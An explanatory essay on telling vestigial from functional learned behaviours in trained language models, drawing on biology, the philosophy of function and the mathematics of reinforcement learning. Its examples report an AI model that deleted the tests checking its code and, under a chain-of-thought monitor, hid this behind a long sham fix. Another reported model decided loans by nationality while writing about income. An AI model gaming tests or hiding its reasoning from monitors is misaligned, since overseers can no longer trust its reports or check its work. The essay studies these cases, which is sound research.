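# How to tell whether a trained model's learned behaviour still does anything useful

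## Learned behaviours, proxies and the question of whether they still help

A learned behaviour is a pattern that training produces in what a machine-learning model outputs or computes. Not every learned behaviour helps the model with its task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times before answering. Yet a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity could predict the answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written a word.

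To test whether the argument is as idle as it looks, we could remove it and see whether the answers get worse, and whether they stay worse after the model has had some training without it. This would be better evidence than the early prediction, because a model can strongly favour an answer at the start and still need the text to catch the cases where that answer is wrong. It would also help to know how the habit arose, since training can reward writing that did nothing to improve the answer.

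### How a model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages of text, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and makes that change. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) explains that after trillions of these changes, the network has internal structures that let it respond fluently to unfamiliar text.

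Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective body of material. Often they use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores instead of imitating a correct next word. The model writes several complete responses, a rule or judge gives each one a score (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The training objective is the loss or reward the algorithm actually optimised, which may differ from what the designers intended.

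Biddulph (2025) stresses in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that this update is crude. It doesn't take into account why a response scored well. If three paragraphs of argument precede a right answer, the update makes both the argument and the answer more likely, whether or not the argument contributed to the answer. Over many responses, text that appears equally often before right and wrong answers should gain little on balance, but text that appears more often before right answers will gain even if it doesn't help produce them. Biddulph was fairly confident of this account but allowed that parts of it could be wrong.

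The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer, and many products hide it from the user. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in August 2026 that these traces "really are just text". They can still help the model, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so a chain of thought can hold intermediate results that the network could not compute in a single pass. A particular chain of thought may not hold any such results.

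Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared and what else changed at the time. Inputs like those in the training data are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically are out-of-distribution. Training shapes behaviour only through the inputs it contains, so what a model does out-of-distribution depends on which of several possible lessons it happened to learn from them.

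### Why training produces proxies

A proxy is something a model tracks or pursues because it correlated with the training objective during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual source for the idea in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. The paper describes an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in all of those mazes. Only a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red would show which rule the agent learned.

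More training on the same mazes would not help, since the data contain nothing to tell doors from redness. Hubinger and colleagues call this unidentifiability, and they add a less obvious version. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that seeks button presses and an agent that seeks lamplight behave in exactly the same way. The data do contain a clue this time, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training selects on behaviour and the behaviour is the same. They put the general point in two lines:

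$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and π is its policy, meaning how it acts. The model selects its policy using its own internal objective, O_mesa. Training selects the weights by how well that policy scores on the training objective, O_base, without measuring O_mesa directly.

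So training can leave proxies in place, and may even favour them because they take less work to follow. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but left people caring about food, mating, community and the avoidance of pain. In the ancestral environment, these were good guides to reproduction and much easier to follow than the goal of reproduction itself. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The liking for sugar is a familiar example of such a proxy. A sweet taste marked out energy-rich food when food was scarce, and people still like it in a supermarket, where it is a much worse guide to what they should eat.

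The comparison should not carry much weight. Hubinger and colleagues call it "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Their paper is theoretical, built on imagined agents, and concerns models that search internally for the action that best meets some objective. A simpler network that just responds to redness, without searching, also has a proxy in the broader sense of the word.

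A proxy can be useful. Redness is an excellent guide as long as the doors stay red. A proxy that stops serving its objective can also keep driving behaviour as strongly as before. One of the paper's cleaning robots values sweeping a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean until the robot gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. DeepSeek-R1's long argument about the New World Order is a different failure, because it may have no effect. Removing the argument might do no harm, whereas removing the value the robot places on sweeping would change almost everything the robot does.

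### Vestigial traits in animals and in models

Biologists have long had to deal with parts that seem to have outlived their use. Senter and Moch (2015), in *A critical survey of vestigial structures in the postcranial skeletons*, define a vestigial structure as one that has lost a major ancestral function, usually shrinking drastically along the way. It may keep some other function. A whale's pelvis no longer has anything to do with walking, but it still anchors muscles of the reproductive system, so anyone who read "vestigial" as "safe to remove" would injure the whale. Usage varies, though. *Paleomimetics* (2022), a paper on design inspired by fossils, reserves the word for traits with no function left and then gives the pelvic bones of whales as an example. (Philosophers disagree about what a function is in the first place.)

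It is harder to tell whether goose bumps still do anything useful. In furry animals, raised hair traps air and keeps the body warm, and many species also raise it when threatened. Humans have too little hair for either purpose, so goose bumps are often cited as a vestigial reflex. *Diverse stimuli induce piloerection and yield varied autonomic responses in humans* (McPhetres, 2024) reports 1,198 episodes in eight people and concludes that the reflex is "not purely vestigial". Skin temperature fell shortly before an episode and rose during it, by about 0.36°C when cold was the trigger. But core temperature did not respond, and fifteen seconds after the peak the skin was only about 0.004°C warmer in strong episodes than in weak ones. McPhetres did not measure changes in the blood vessels, which also regulate heat, and does not claim that the raised hairs caused the warming. The study shows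 that goose bumps accompany a change in temperature, but showing that they contribute to it would require preventing them and checking whether the skin still warmed.

In trained models, too, a feature can be present without contributing anything. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) suggests that some features of a finished model may be like the human tailbone, having lost a function they had earlier in training, while others may be like junk DNA, side effects that never did anything. A researcher who looks only at the finished model can easily mistake either kind for something important.

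Natural selection and gradient descent both work by small local changes without looking ahead, and neither has a step that removes what is no longer useful. A feature's presence at the end of either process is therefore weak evidence that it does anything. But Saphra grants that gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution", and three differences between them affect what a researcher can infer.

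Natural selection acts on many individuals, some with a trait and some without, and biologists can also compare species. Senter and Moch, for example, called a bone vestigial only after finding its full-sized counterpart in three successive related groups. A training run adjusts one set of weights, so a single model has no population to compare. The nearest substitutes are earlier checkpoints and repeated runs from different random starting points, but Saphra told Quanta Magazine that outsiders rarely get either for large models.

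Models also don't inherit structures in the biological sense. Animals rebuild each organ from DNA in every generation, while a model's weights carry over from one update to the next. A fine-tuned model has a parent of sorts, but it receives the parent's weights rather than instructions for growing new ones. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution can shape a brain only through the limited information in genes, which puts pressure on the brain to be compact, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. A useless structure in a network may therefore face less pressure to disappear.

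Training is also far shorter than evolution. Whales have gone without working hind legs for about 40 million years, while a training run may be over in weeks, so a behaviour that stopped helping halfway through may survive only because training ended before it could fade. However, developers can record a training run completely, replay it, and change one thing to see what follows, which palaeontologists can't do with whale evolution.

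### Why the answer matters

Explaining a model correctly depends on knowing whether its learned behaviours still help. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing such neurons from forming during training improves performance, so the networks don't need them to recognise those classes, even though their responses suggest otherwise. Shutting a neuron off in the trained model is a stronger test than observing its responses, but Saphra warns that this can also mislead, because the neuron may interact with so much of the network that the resulting damage reveals little about its own function.

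Whether a behaviour still helps also determines whether it is safe to remove. Boppana and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as their classifier reached 95% confidence and taking the classifier's answer as final. On MMLU, a set of largely factual exam questions, this cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The lost 3% suggests that some of the missing text was useful. The method of removal matters too. Biddulph thinks that penalising length in training might well remove useless text, but advises against it because the same penalty would encourage a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words.

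The reasoning a model writes down may not be the reasoning that determines what it does. This matters because people often monitor AI systems for misconduct by reading the chain of thought, which works only if the text bears on the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) found that the chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its conclusion, even on realistic prompts with no planted bias. In an experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025), a model decided loan applications by nationality while writing about income and employment. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity sometimes revealed whether it would call an outside tool before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to reverse the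 choice, which worked in between 7% and 79% of cases depending on the model and the test, the chain of thought often justified the new choice.

Chains of thought still help models reach the right answer on some tasks. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared accuracy with and without written reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B, reasoning barely changed accuracy on spotting anachronisms (87.4% without, 87.8% with) but raised it from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction. The final answer was also harder to predict in advance on the logic task, as one would expect if the model was working it out in the text. The usefulness of written reasoning also varies in DeepSeek-R1. On a question about Python, the classifier used by Boppana and colleagues reached 90% confidence in one answer. At the 38th step, the text brought up a difference between two versions of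 Python, and both the text and the classifier's prediction changed to another answer. The researchers would have recorded the wrong answer if they had stopped the model at 90%.

The classifier's result also needs careful interpretation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, just before its text names a wrong candidate. Classifiers could predict the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, little better than chance. A classifier that seems to detect a settled decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. In another model on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate, and Han and colleagues could not establish why. The objection has less force in the New World Order case, which is closer to that second setting and where the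 prediction came before the model had written any text. But the prediction doesn't show whether the model would have answered as reliably without the argument.

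## Deciding what counts as functional and what counts as vestigial

Philosophers of biology define "function" in several ways, and a trait or a trained behaviour can be functional under one definition but not another. A coding experiment by OpenAI, which Biddulph discusses in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, is a good test case.

OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by deleting the tests that checked its code. When only the result counted, the model wrote a short, open plan to delete the tests and then deleted them. In another run, a monitor penalised the model for mentioning the cheating. The model then wrote a very long chain of thought that looked like an honest attempt to fix the code, ended with a vague phrase about adapting the test, and deleted the tests anyway.

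Biddulph guesses that the long attempt is left over from a time when the model really was trying to fix the code. On this account, the model occasionally deleted the tests after an attempt failed, and it scored well when it didn't announce the deletion, so training reinforced both the deletion and the attempt that came before it. Biddulph does not check this against earlier checkpoints. Even if the guess is right, the attempt has a function under some of the definitions but not others.

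### What philosophers mean by a function

Much of the modern debate goes back to a 1973 article by Larry Wright. For Wright, the function of a thing is the effect that explains why it is there. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but it isn't there because of the noise, so making the noise is not its function.

Selected-effects accounts develop this idea using natural selection. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Under Millikan's broader definition (1989), an item has the function F, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists because they did F. *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths, 1993) uses the liver to show which effects this excludes. Livers store glycogen, which helps explain why animals have them. They also house parasitic flukes,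 but that is not why animals have livers.

On this view, the function of the coding model's attempt is to fix code, if it was first rewarded for fixing code. It keeps that function even though the model now deletes the tests instead, just as a broken corkscrew is still for removing corks.

Natural selection has not acted on the model, but Griffiths extends the account to tools that people improve by trial and error, copying the shapes that work without always knowing why. Reinforcement learning selects among a model's responses in a similar way. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* drops the requirement of reproduction and counts an activity as a function if it helped its bearer persist when others in the population did not. For a single model, the population would have to be something like the responses it samples during training.

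The problem with the selected-effects account of function is that a trait may never lose its function. Buller quotes a later definition by Millikan that requires only selection "at some point in this history". By that definition, the human appendix would still have the function of housing bacteria that digest cellulose. Griffiths objects that Millikan's analysis doesn't separate traits that work now from relics of past adaptation, a distinction biologists need.

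Causal-role accounts define function without reference to history. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argues that part of a system has the function of doing a task if it can do that task in the system, and if a good explanation of how the system can do some larger thing relies on that ability. For example, an assembly line can produce a finished product because each worker can do a particular task, and that task is the worker's function. If the line makes two products, a worker's skill may have a function in making only one of them.

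A function in Cummins's sense need not be useful. He says that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly. Almost anything can have a function in this sense if we can freely choose which capacity of the system to explain. Griffiths gives the example of a piece of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and works as a one-way valve.

Whether the coding model's attempt has a causal role depends on which capacity we want to explain. It has no role in passing the task if the model would have deleted the tests just as reliably without it. It might have a role in getting past the monitor. Biddulph at first thought the text was there for the monitor's benefit, but later decided this wasn't quite right.

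Philosophers still dispute whether a causal-role account of function can do without history. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that it needs history to explain dysfunction. A stopped heart isn't contributing to circulation, so something else has to explain why it should be. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson's argument rests on a misinterpretation. The dispute matters less if we only want to know whether a behaviour contributes, not whether it is failing to do what it should.

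A third approach counts only the recent part of a trait's history. Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, calls such theories "Modern History" versions and attributes them to Peter Godfrey-Smith (in a 1994 article) and Griffiths. On these theories, a trait has the function F only if selection has recently favoured individuals with the trait because it does F. The appendix therefore has no function. The coding model's attempt has none either if enough training has passed since it last earned a reward by fixing code.

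Schwartz objects that a useful trait may not have undergone any recent selection, because every individual already has it. The same thing can happen late in training. Once nearly all of a model's responses include careful working, few responses without it remain for comparison, so the scores no longer reinforce the working, even if every correct answer depends on it. Schwartz would replace the requirement of recent selection with one of continuing usefulness.

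Griffiths deals with the problem of variation by specifying how long "recent" is. The period must be long enough that a useless trait would be expected to shrink significantly, given the mutation rate and population size. A trait is a vestige relative to a function F if, for at least that long, it has not helped its bearers by doing F. It is a vestige outright if this is true of every function it has had. An organ therefore does not become a vestige after one bad season. A vestige can stay at full size if the mutations that would have shrunk it did not occur.

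In training, the equivalent period would be the number of updates after which a useless behaviour should have faded noticeably, given how often the model tries responses without it. If the coding model hardly ever leaves out the attempt, that number could be very large. If a developer releases a model and stops changing its weights, there is no variation, so a behaviour that stopped helping on the day of release would never become a vestige in Griffiths's sense, however long people used the model. That result is reasonable for a biologist explaining how traits evolve, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to remove the behaviour.

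### Whether it helped before and whether it helps now

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, argues for keeping two notions of function instead of unifying them. This works well for trained models, where we can ask separately whether a behaviour contributed earlier in training and whether it contributes now. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, make a similar distinction in biology. The appendix is an adaptation, because it evolved by helping our ancestors, but it is no longer adaptive. Reading isn't an adaptation, though it is adaptive in most modern societies.

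A behaviour "contributes" to an objective, as the term is used here, if the model does worse without it and still does worse after the model has had a chance to adapt. This is a stricter requirement than having a causal role. Cummins points out that the left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood even though the right kidney could normally do it alone. Biddulph suggests that a chain of thought and the model's internal processing may similarly duplicate each other's work. If so, removing the text would not make the model do worse, and the text would not count as contributing, although it might have a causal role in Cummins's sense.

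The two questions give four possibilities:

| | Contributes now | Does not contribute now |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributed earlier** | **Functional throughout:** the liver's storage of glycogen; written steps in a proof that the model has never been able to do in a single pass | **Vestigial:** the appendix; the coding model's attempt at a fix, if Biddulph is right |
| **Did not contribute earlier** | **Newly useful:** reading; a stock phrase that the model has come to use as a signal | **Incidental:** the noise of the heart; the loan model's remarks about income |

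Arditi and colleagues trained the loan model to decide applications by nationality while it wrote about income and employment. The reward ignored income, so the model's remarks about income never helped it find the rewarded answer. Training reinforced them only because they appeared alongside that answer.

The stock phrase example is a variation on a possibility Biddulph raises in a footnote, that the model might write some indicator in its chain of thought when the applicant is Canadian, then use it to choose its answer. If the phrase first appeared near Canadian applications by chance, and the model later began using it this way, the phrase would have gone from incidental to useful.

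Someone who wants to shorten a model's output can treat vestigial and incidental text alike, since neither contributes now. The difference matters more if conditions change. The coding model's attempts to fix code once worked, so they might work again if the model could no longer delete the tests. There is no record of the loan model's remarks about income ever helping it apply the nationality rule.

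Biologists have their own names for parts of this table. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word "spandrel" from architecture, where it means the tapering space that appears when a builder sets a dome on arches, whether or not anyone wants it. In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of how an organism is built. In the table, it counts as incidental at first, and as newly useful if the organism finds a use for it.

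Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that is useful now but did not evolve for its present use. The term covers useful by-products and traits that have changed from one use to another. For example, feathers seem to have provided insulation before they helped birds fly. Millikan (2021) treats exaptations and useful spandrels as kinds of Cummins function, because what they do now contributes to something but doesn't explain how they arose.

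The table needs a further question because it would put feathers in the same box as the liver. Feathers helped before and help now, but their contribution has changed. A behaviour is repurposed if it now contributes in a different way from the one for which training first reinforced it. Griffiths describes traits as vestigial relative to a particular function. In an example he takes from Darwin, some primates bared their teeth to prepare for an attack and later also to express anger. In humans only the expression remains, so baring the teeth is vestigial as a preparation for biting and functional as communication. If the coding model's attempt did help it to get past the monitor, the attempt would be vestigial as a way of fixing code and functional as a disguise.

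### What a verdict has to specify

Whether a behaviour counts as vestigial can depend on the objective, the inputs, the time, and how far the model may adapt to losing the behaviour, so we have to specify all four.

The objective might be the reward, what the designers intended, or what is good for the user. Biologists face the same choice when a trait benefits one organism at the expense of another. Galls on an oak tree have a function for the wasps that cause them but none for the tree, as Griffiths notes. He also imagines pigeon breeders who select for long tails because they wrongly believe that long tails make pigeons faster. The breeders want speed, but the tail benefits the pigeons by fooling the breeders into breeding from them. Human raters who mistook length for care could likewise train a model to pad its answers. The padding would increase the reward without helping to achieve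 what the designers intended.

Conversely, text that doesn't affect the reward may still be useful to a person reading it. In a comment under his post, Biddulph suggests that the loan model's chain of thought could be useful in this way even if the model doesn't use it, because it gives some information, though unreliable, about what the model would once have thought. He compares this to how biologists learn from fossils.

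A behaviour can help on some inputs and not on others. Cummins discusses the contractile vacuole, a structure that pumps excess water out of single-celled freshwater organisms. Marine species have it too, although they have no excess water to remove. Likewise, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning may have added nothing to its answer about the New World Order, but it accompanied a change of answer on the Python question. Averages can hide this difference, since a habit of checking that corrects one answer in a thousand will barely affect average accuracy. Someone who depends on that answer will still want the model to keep checking.

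The time we specify has to include a starting point as well as the present. If we start at the beginning of reinforcement learning, the loan model's remarks about income are incidental. But the model first learned to write by predicting text, and writing about income presumably helped it predict what real loan assessments contain. If we start there, and count prediction as the earlier objective, the remarks are vestigial. Neither starting point is wrong, but two researchers who chose different ones could disagree about whether the remarks are vestigial even if they agreed about everything the model did.

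Whether the model is allowed to adapt to the removal can matter as much as any of these. Andy Arditi tested the loan model by making it give its recommendation immediately. It followed the nationality rule 99.5% of the time with its usual reasoning and 73.6% without it. When he also changed the instructions so that they no longer asked for an analysis, it followed the rule 81.3% of the time. Taken at face value, the reasoning contributes a good deal. Biddulph believes that the model did worse only because it was in an unfamiliar situation, which would make the loss an artefact of removing the reasoning. Training the model briefly without the reasoning would show whether the loss disappeared, but the experiment did not include this step.

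Too much retraining can make a useful behaviour look idle. If we train a model for long enough without the behaviour, it may learn a new way of doing the same job, so its recovery won't show that the behaviour did nothing. Cummins notes that a heart isn't strictly necessary for circulation, since surgeons can use an artificial pump, but this doesn't mean the patient's heart had been doing nothing. The retraining should be long enough for the model to get used to the change but too short for it to learn a replacement. Choosing that length is a matter of judgement, so a verdict should include the amount of retraining.

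A complete verdict on the coding model might therefore be that, at the final checkpoint and on tasks like those in training, the attempt at a fix adds nothing to the reward after a small, specified amount of training without it. This is more specific than "the attempt is vestigial", so another researcher could check it.

An attempt judged vestigial can still have effects, just as the appendix can become inflamed and be fatal. Vestigial text takes time and money to produce, and it can influence what the model writes afterwards. It can also mislead people, since someone who read only the coding model's chain of thought would see a long and apparently sincere effort to fix the code.

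### The dispute over "vestigially useful" text

Some models write chains of thought that are partly unreadable, with unrelated words run together. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, suggests that this text may be "vestigially useful". The words would not contain any of the reasoning, but they would still help the model, for instance by triggering further forward passes in which the reasoning happens. (A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces the next word or part of a word.) Jose describes such words as "not causally useful", but this can't be meant literally, because a word that triggers useful processing is a cause of the result regardless of its meaning.

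Jose credits Biddulph with the name and basic idea of vestigial reasoning, but Biddulph's reply in the comments rejects Jose's use of the term. Biddulph says "vestigial" implies "useless", and that he meant text that does not help the trained model at all, either because it stopped being useful during training or because it was never useful and training reinforced it by accident. His definition therefore covers both the vestigial and incidental boxes of the table, while Jose applies the term to text that belongs in neither.

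Biddulph reconsidered after recalling that the loan model did worse without its reasoning. He allowed that there is "a very loose sense" in which vestigial text could be useful. If a model is used to seeing certain meaningless words before it answers, removing them might confuse it, so the words help it avoid confusion. He still distinguished this from Jose's account, in which the words seem to give the model information that it uses. Another commenter thought it more natural not to count keeping the input familiar as a use.

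The commenter's usage is better for deciding what to remove. Under the other usage, any habit would count as useful simply because the model was used to it, and hardly anything would be vestigial. On the definition above, text that only prevents confusion does not contribute, because the model would recover after a little training without it. If the model still did worse after that training, the text would be functional, and calling it vestigial as well would obscure this. The text would be newly useful if it had never helped before, or repurposed if it had once helped in another way.

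Another possibility is that the model needs to write something at that point only to gain the extra forward passes, so a row of dots would work just as well. The length of the text would then be functional but its wording would not, and a single verdict on the whole text would be wrong about one of them. Jose's idea of a trigger is compatible with this, although some of the words might also matter individually.

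Some biologists would restrict the word "vestige" for a different reason. They would keep it for the remains of a species' evolution and exclude anything left over from an individual's development. The umbilical vein, for example, carries blood from the placenta before birth and withers into a ligament afterwards. Male nipples are also a remnant of development, because they form before the embryo starts to develop as male or female and aren't left over from male ancestors that produced milk. The difference between vestigial and incidental therefore exists within development too, since the ligament was once a working vein but male nipples never served to produce milk.

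Training resembles the development of an embryo in that a single model changes continuously throughout. But an embryo follows inherited instructions that normally produce much the same result each time, while a network has no such plan for its finished structure. Its training proceeds by trial and correction, which is why Biddulph compares reinforcement learning to evolution. Selection also doesn't have to take place over generations. Griffiths mentions the clonal selection theory of antibodies, which describes a process inside a single body, as a possible parallel to natural selection.

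Training resembles development in what changes, but the process of change is more like evolution. The resemblance to evolution matters more here because selected-effects accounts define a trait's function by the process that kept the trait. The word "vestigial" can therefore reasonably apply to trained models.

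## Finding out what the behaviour was rewarded for

The coding model's long attempt at a fix is vestigial only if such attempts once earned reward by fixing code. Otherwise, it is incidental. The finished model could look the same in both cases, so the evidence has to come from the training run.

Naomi Saphra thinks researchers often go wrong by ignoring this evidence. Her essay in The Gradient begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans believed the egg honoured the host by giving it a chance to show Christian hospitality. They had correctly observed that the host feeds the cuckoo chick eagerly, but they needed to know how the cuckoo's habits evolved to see that it was exploiting the host. Interpretability is the study of how networks work internally, and Saphra calls explaining a network from its final state alone "interpretability creationism".

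Networks can reach similar final states for different reasons. In language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure often have similar internal representations. This could mean that the model builds sentences out of nested phrases, or only that such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. Saphra favours the nested-phrase explanation for some models because of how they learn. These models pick up relations between nearby words early on, and later learn longer relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

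She doesn't claim that every question needs a history; people knew long before Darwin that eyes see. She also doesn't think that history can replace experiments: "Causal claims require interventions!"

### Evidence from the training run

A researcher can start by making the same measurement on several checkpoints. Saphra did this after her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. One cluster might have been made up of slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. But the checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it over time. Runs could therefore get stuck in the worse cluster, although some moved to the better one.

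If Biddulph's guess about the coding model is right, early checkpoints should produce attempts that fix the code so that it passes the tests, and later ones should produce similar attempts that end by deleting the tests. If the early attempts almost never worked, the guess is probably wrong.

The order of events can also rule out explanations, because a behaviour that appears only after scores have risen can't have caused the rise. Saphra told Quanta Magazine about a type of language model in which an internal structure formed just before the model began improving quickly at difficult grammar. This suggests that the structure helped, though something else could have caused both.

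The next step is to take many responses to the same prompt, separate those that contain the behaviour from those that don't, and compare their rewards. Using the same prompt matters because a model might show the behaviour mostly on easy problems, where it scores well anyway. If the total reward has several parts, each part needs its own comparison.

A reward audit will miss behaviours that the model learned by imitation, so the researcher should also search the fine-tuning data for examples of the behaviour and find out where they came from. An earlier model with the same behaviour may have generated them.

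The strongest evidence about a behaviour's history comes from training models under different conditions. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle-like tasks and rewarded only its answers. Before and after training, they cut its reasoning short at successive points and made it answer immediately. They then scored how much the probability of its final answer differed from that after the full reasoning, with zero meaning that the reasoning text made no difference. The score fell on 19 tasks, and it was below 0.1 on 18 tasks after training.

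Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had ended up with little influence and was too vague for another model to follow, the models that answered directly were more accurate by 0.053 on average. On tasks where the reasoning was influential or easy to follow, the reasoning models were more accurate by 0.18. So reasoning was unnecessary for learning the first group of tasks, though a model that did reason might still have used its reasoning during training.

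They also varied the model's starting point on eight tasks where the reasoning had little influence. Without prior fine-tuning, the score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. When they first fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of good reasoning, it rose to about 0.4. The reward was the same both times, so auditing the reward alone would not have explained the difference.

### How a behaviour gains and loses support

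Consider a behaviour that a response either contains or doesn't, such as checking the arithmetic before answering. Let p be the probability that the model does it. The network sets p through a number called the logit, z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so raising the logit makes the behaviour more likely. If responses earn R₁ on average with the behaviour and R₀ without it, the expected reward is

$$J = pR_1 + (1-p)R_0$$

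Training moves the logit in the direction that increases J. Since p changes with z at the rate p(1−p), the expected push on the logit is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

In practice, the algorithm has to work from sampled responses. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the rule for a single sample. For a response with reward R, the behaviour's logit changes in proportion to (1−p)(R−B) if the behaviour occurs and −p(R−B) if it doesn't, where B is a baseline such as the average reward. Averaging over the two cases cancels the baseline and gives the same formula.

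The table applies the formula to some made-up rewards:

| Situation | p | Reward with | Reward without | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour helps and is fairly common | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| It helps just as much but is almost universal | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| The model now succeeds either way | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The model succeeds either way, but the behaviour has a small cost | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.0001 |

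In the third row, the behaviour no longer helps, but the reward gives training no reason to remove it, so it will stay at 99% unless something else, such as weight decay, changes it. Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks weights unless the loss counteracts it. If the behaviour slightly lowers the reward, training does reduce it, but about 500 times more weakly than the original benefit increased it.

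Training can also penalise a behaviour without anyone intending it. The coding model dropped words like "the" and "is" from its chain of thought. Biddulph suggests that some responses ran out of room and received no reward, which would have favoured shorter phrasing. The useless attempts at a fix survived this pressure, he guesses, because they were never long enough to make a response run out of room.

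When a model has more than two options, the push on each is its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. The push on an option can therefore start positive and turn negative, even if the option's success rate never changes. Suppose a model uses three methods that succeed 90%, 60% and 20% of the time, and it chooses them 5%, 55% and 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 45.5%. The 60% method is above average and gets a push of 0.080, while the best method gets only 0.022 because the model rarely tries it. Once the average passes 60%, the push on the 60% method becomes negative.

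Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, a second-best method can delay the adoption of the best one for a very long time. In their experiments, reinforcement learning mainly changed how often a model used each of its existing methods, and often left each method's success rate about the same.

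An option can also beat an equally good one because it is more common. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that if every correct response gets the same credit, the most frequent form of correct solution collects the most credit in total. Suppose 40% of responses are correct and padded, 20% are correct and concise, and the rest are wrong. If the model chooses among these as three separate options, the padded form gets a push of 0.16 and the concise form gets 0.08, so the padding spreads even though it adds nothing to the concise solution.

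Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one they started with, and this can work against such drift. Chen and colleagues show that the best possible policy under the penalty is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(r \mid q) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p_{\text{succ}}(r)}{\beta}\right)\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)$$

Here r is a method, q is the question, p_succ is the method's success rate, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Two equally successful methods keep the same relative odds as in the reference model. The penalty therefore tends to remove a useless habit that arose during reinforcement learning but preserve one that the model had from the start. But the penalty is weak at typical settings. With β = 0.001, an advantage of one percentage point in success rate multiplies a method's relative odds by about 22,000. Training may also stop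 well before the optimum.

### Whether training rewards correlation or cause

Biddulph claims that training reinforces text that accompanies a right answer, whether or not the text helped produce it. This is correct for a single update. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's score with the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that when only the final result earns a reward, every word in a response gets the same credit, including filler.

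Over many samples, however, much of this misplaced credit cancels out. The policy gradient theorem gives the average direction of the updates:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} A(w_i; h_i)\,\nabla \log P(w_i; h_i)\Big]$$

Here h_i is the prompt and everything written so far, w_i is the next word, and P is the probability the model gives that word. The advantage A is the expected reward after writing the word minus the expected reward before choosing it. Suppose a model often writes "clearly" after it has found the right method. The word is correlated with success, but the model would have succeeded without it, so its advantage is zero. Responses that omit "clearly" after the same good start also score well, and rewarding them lowers the word's probability again.

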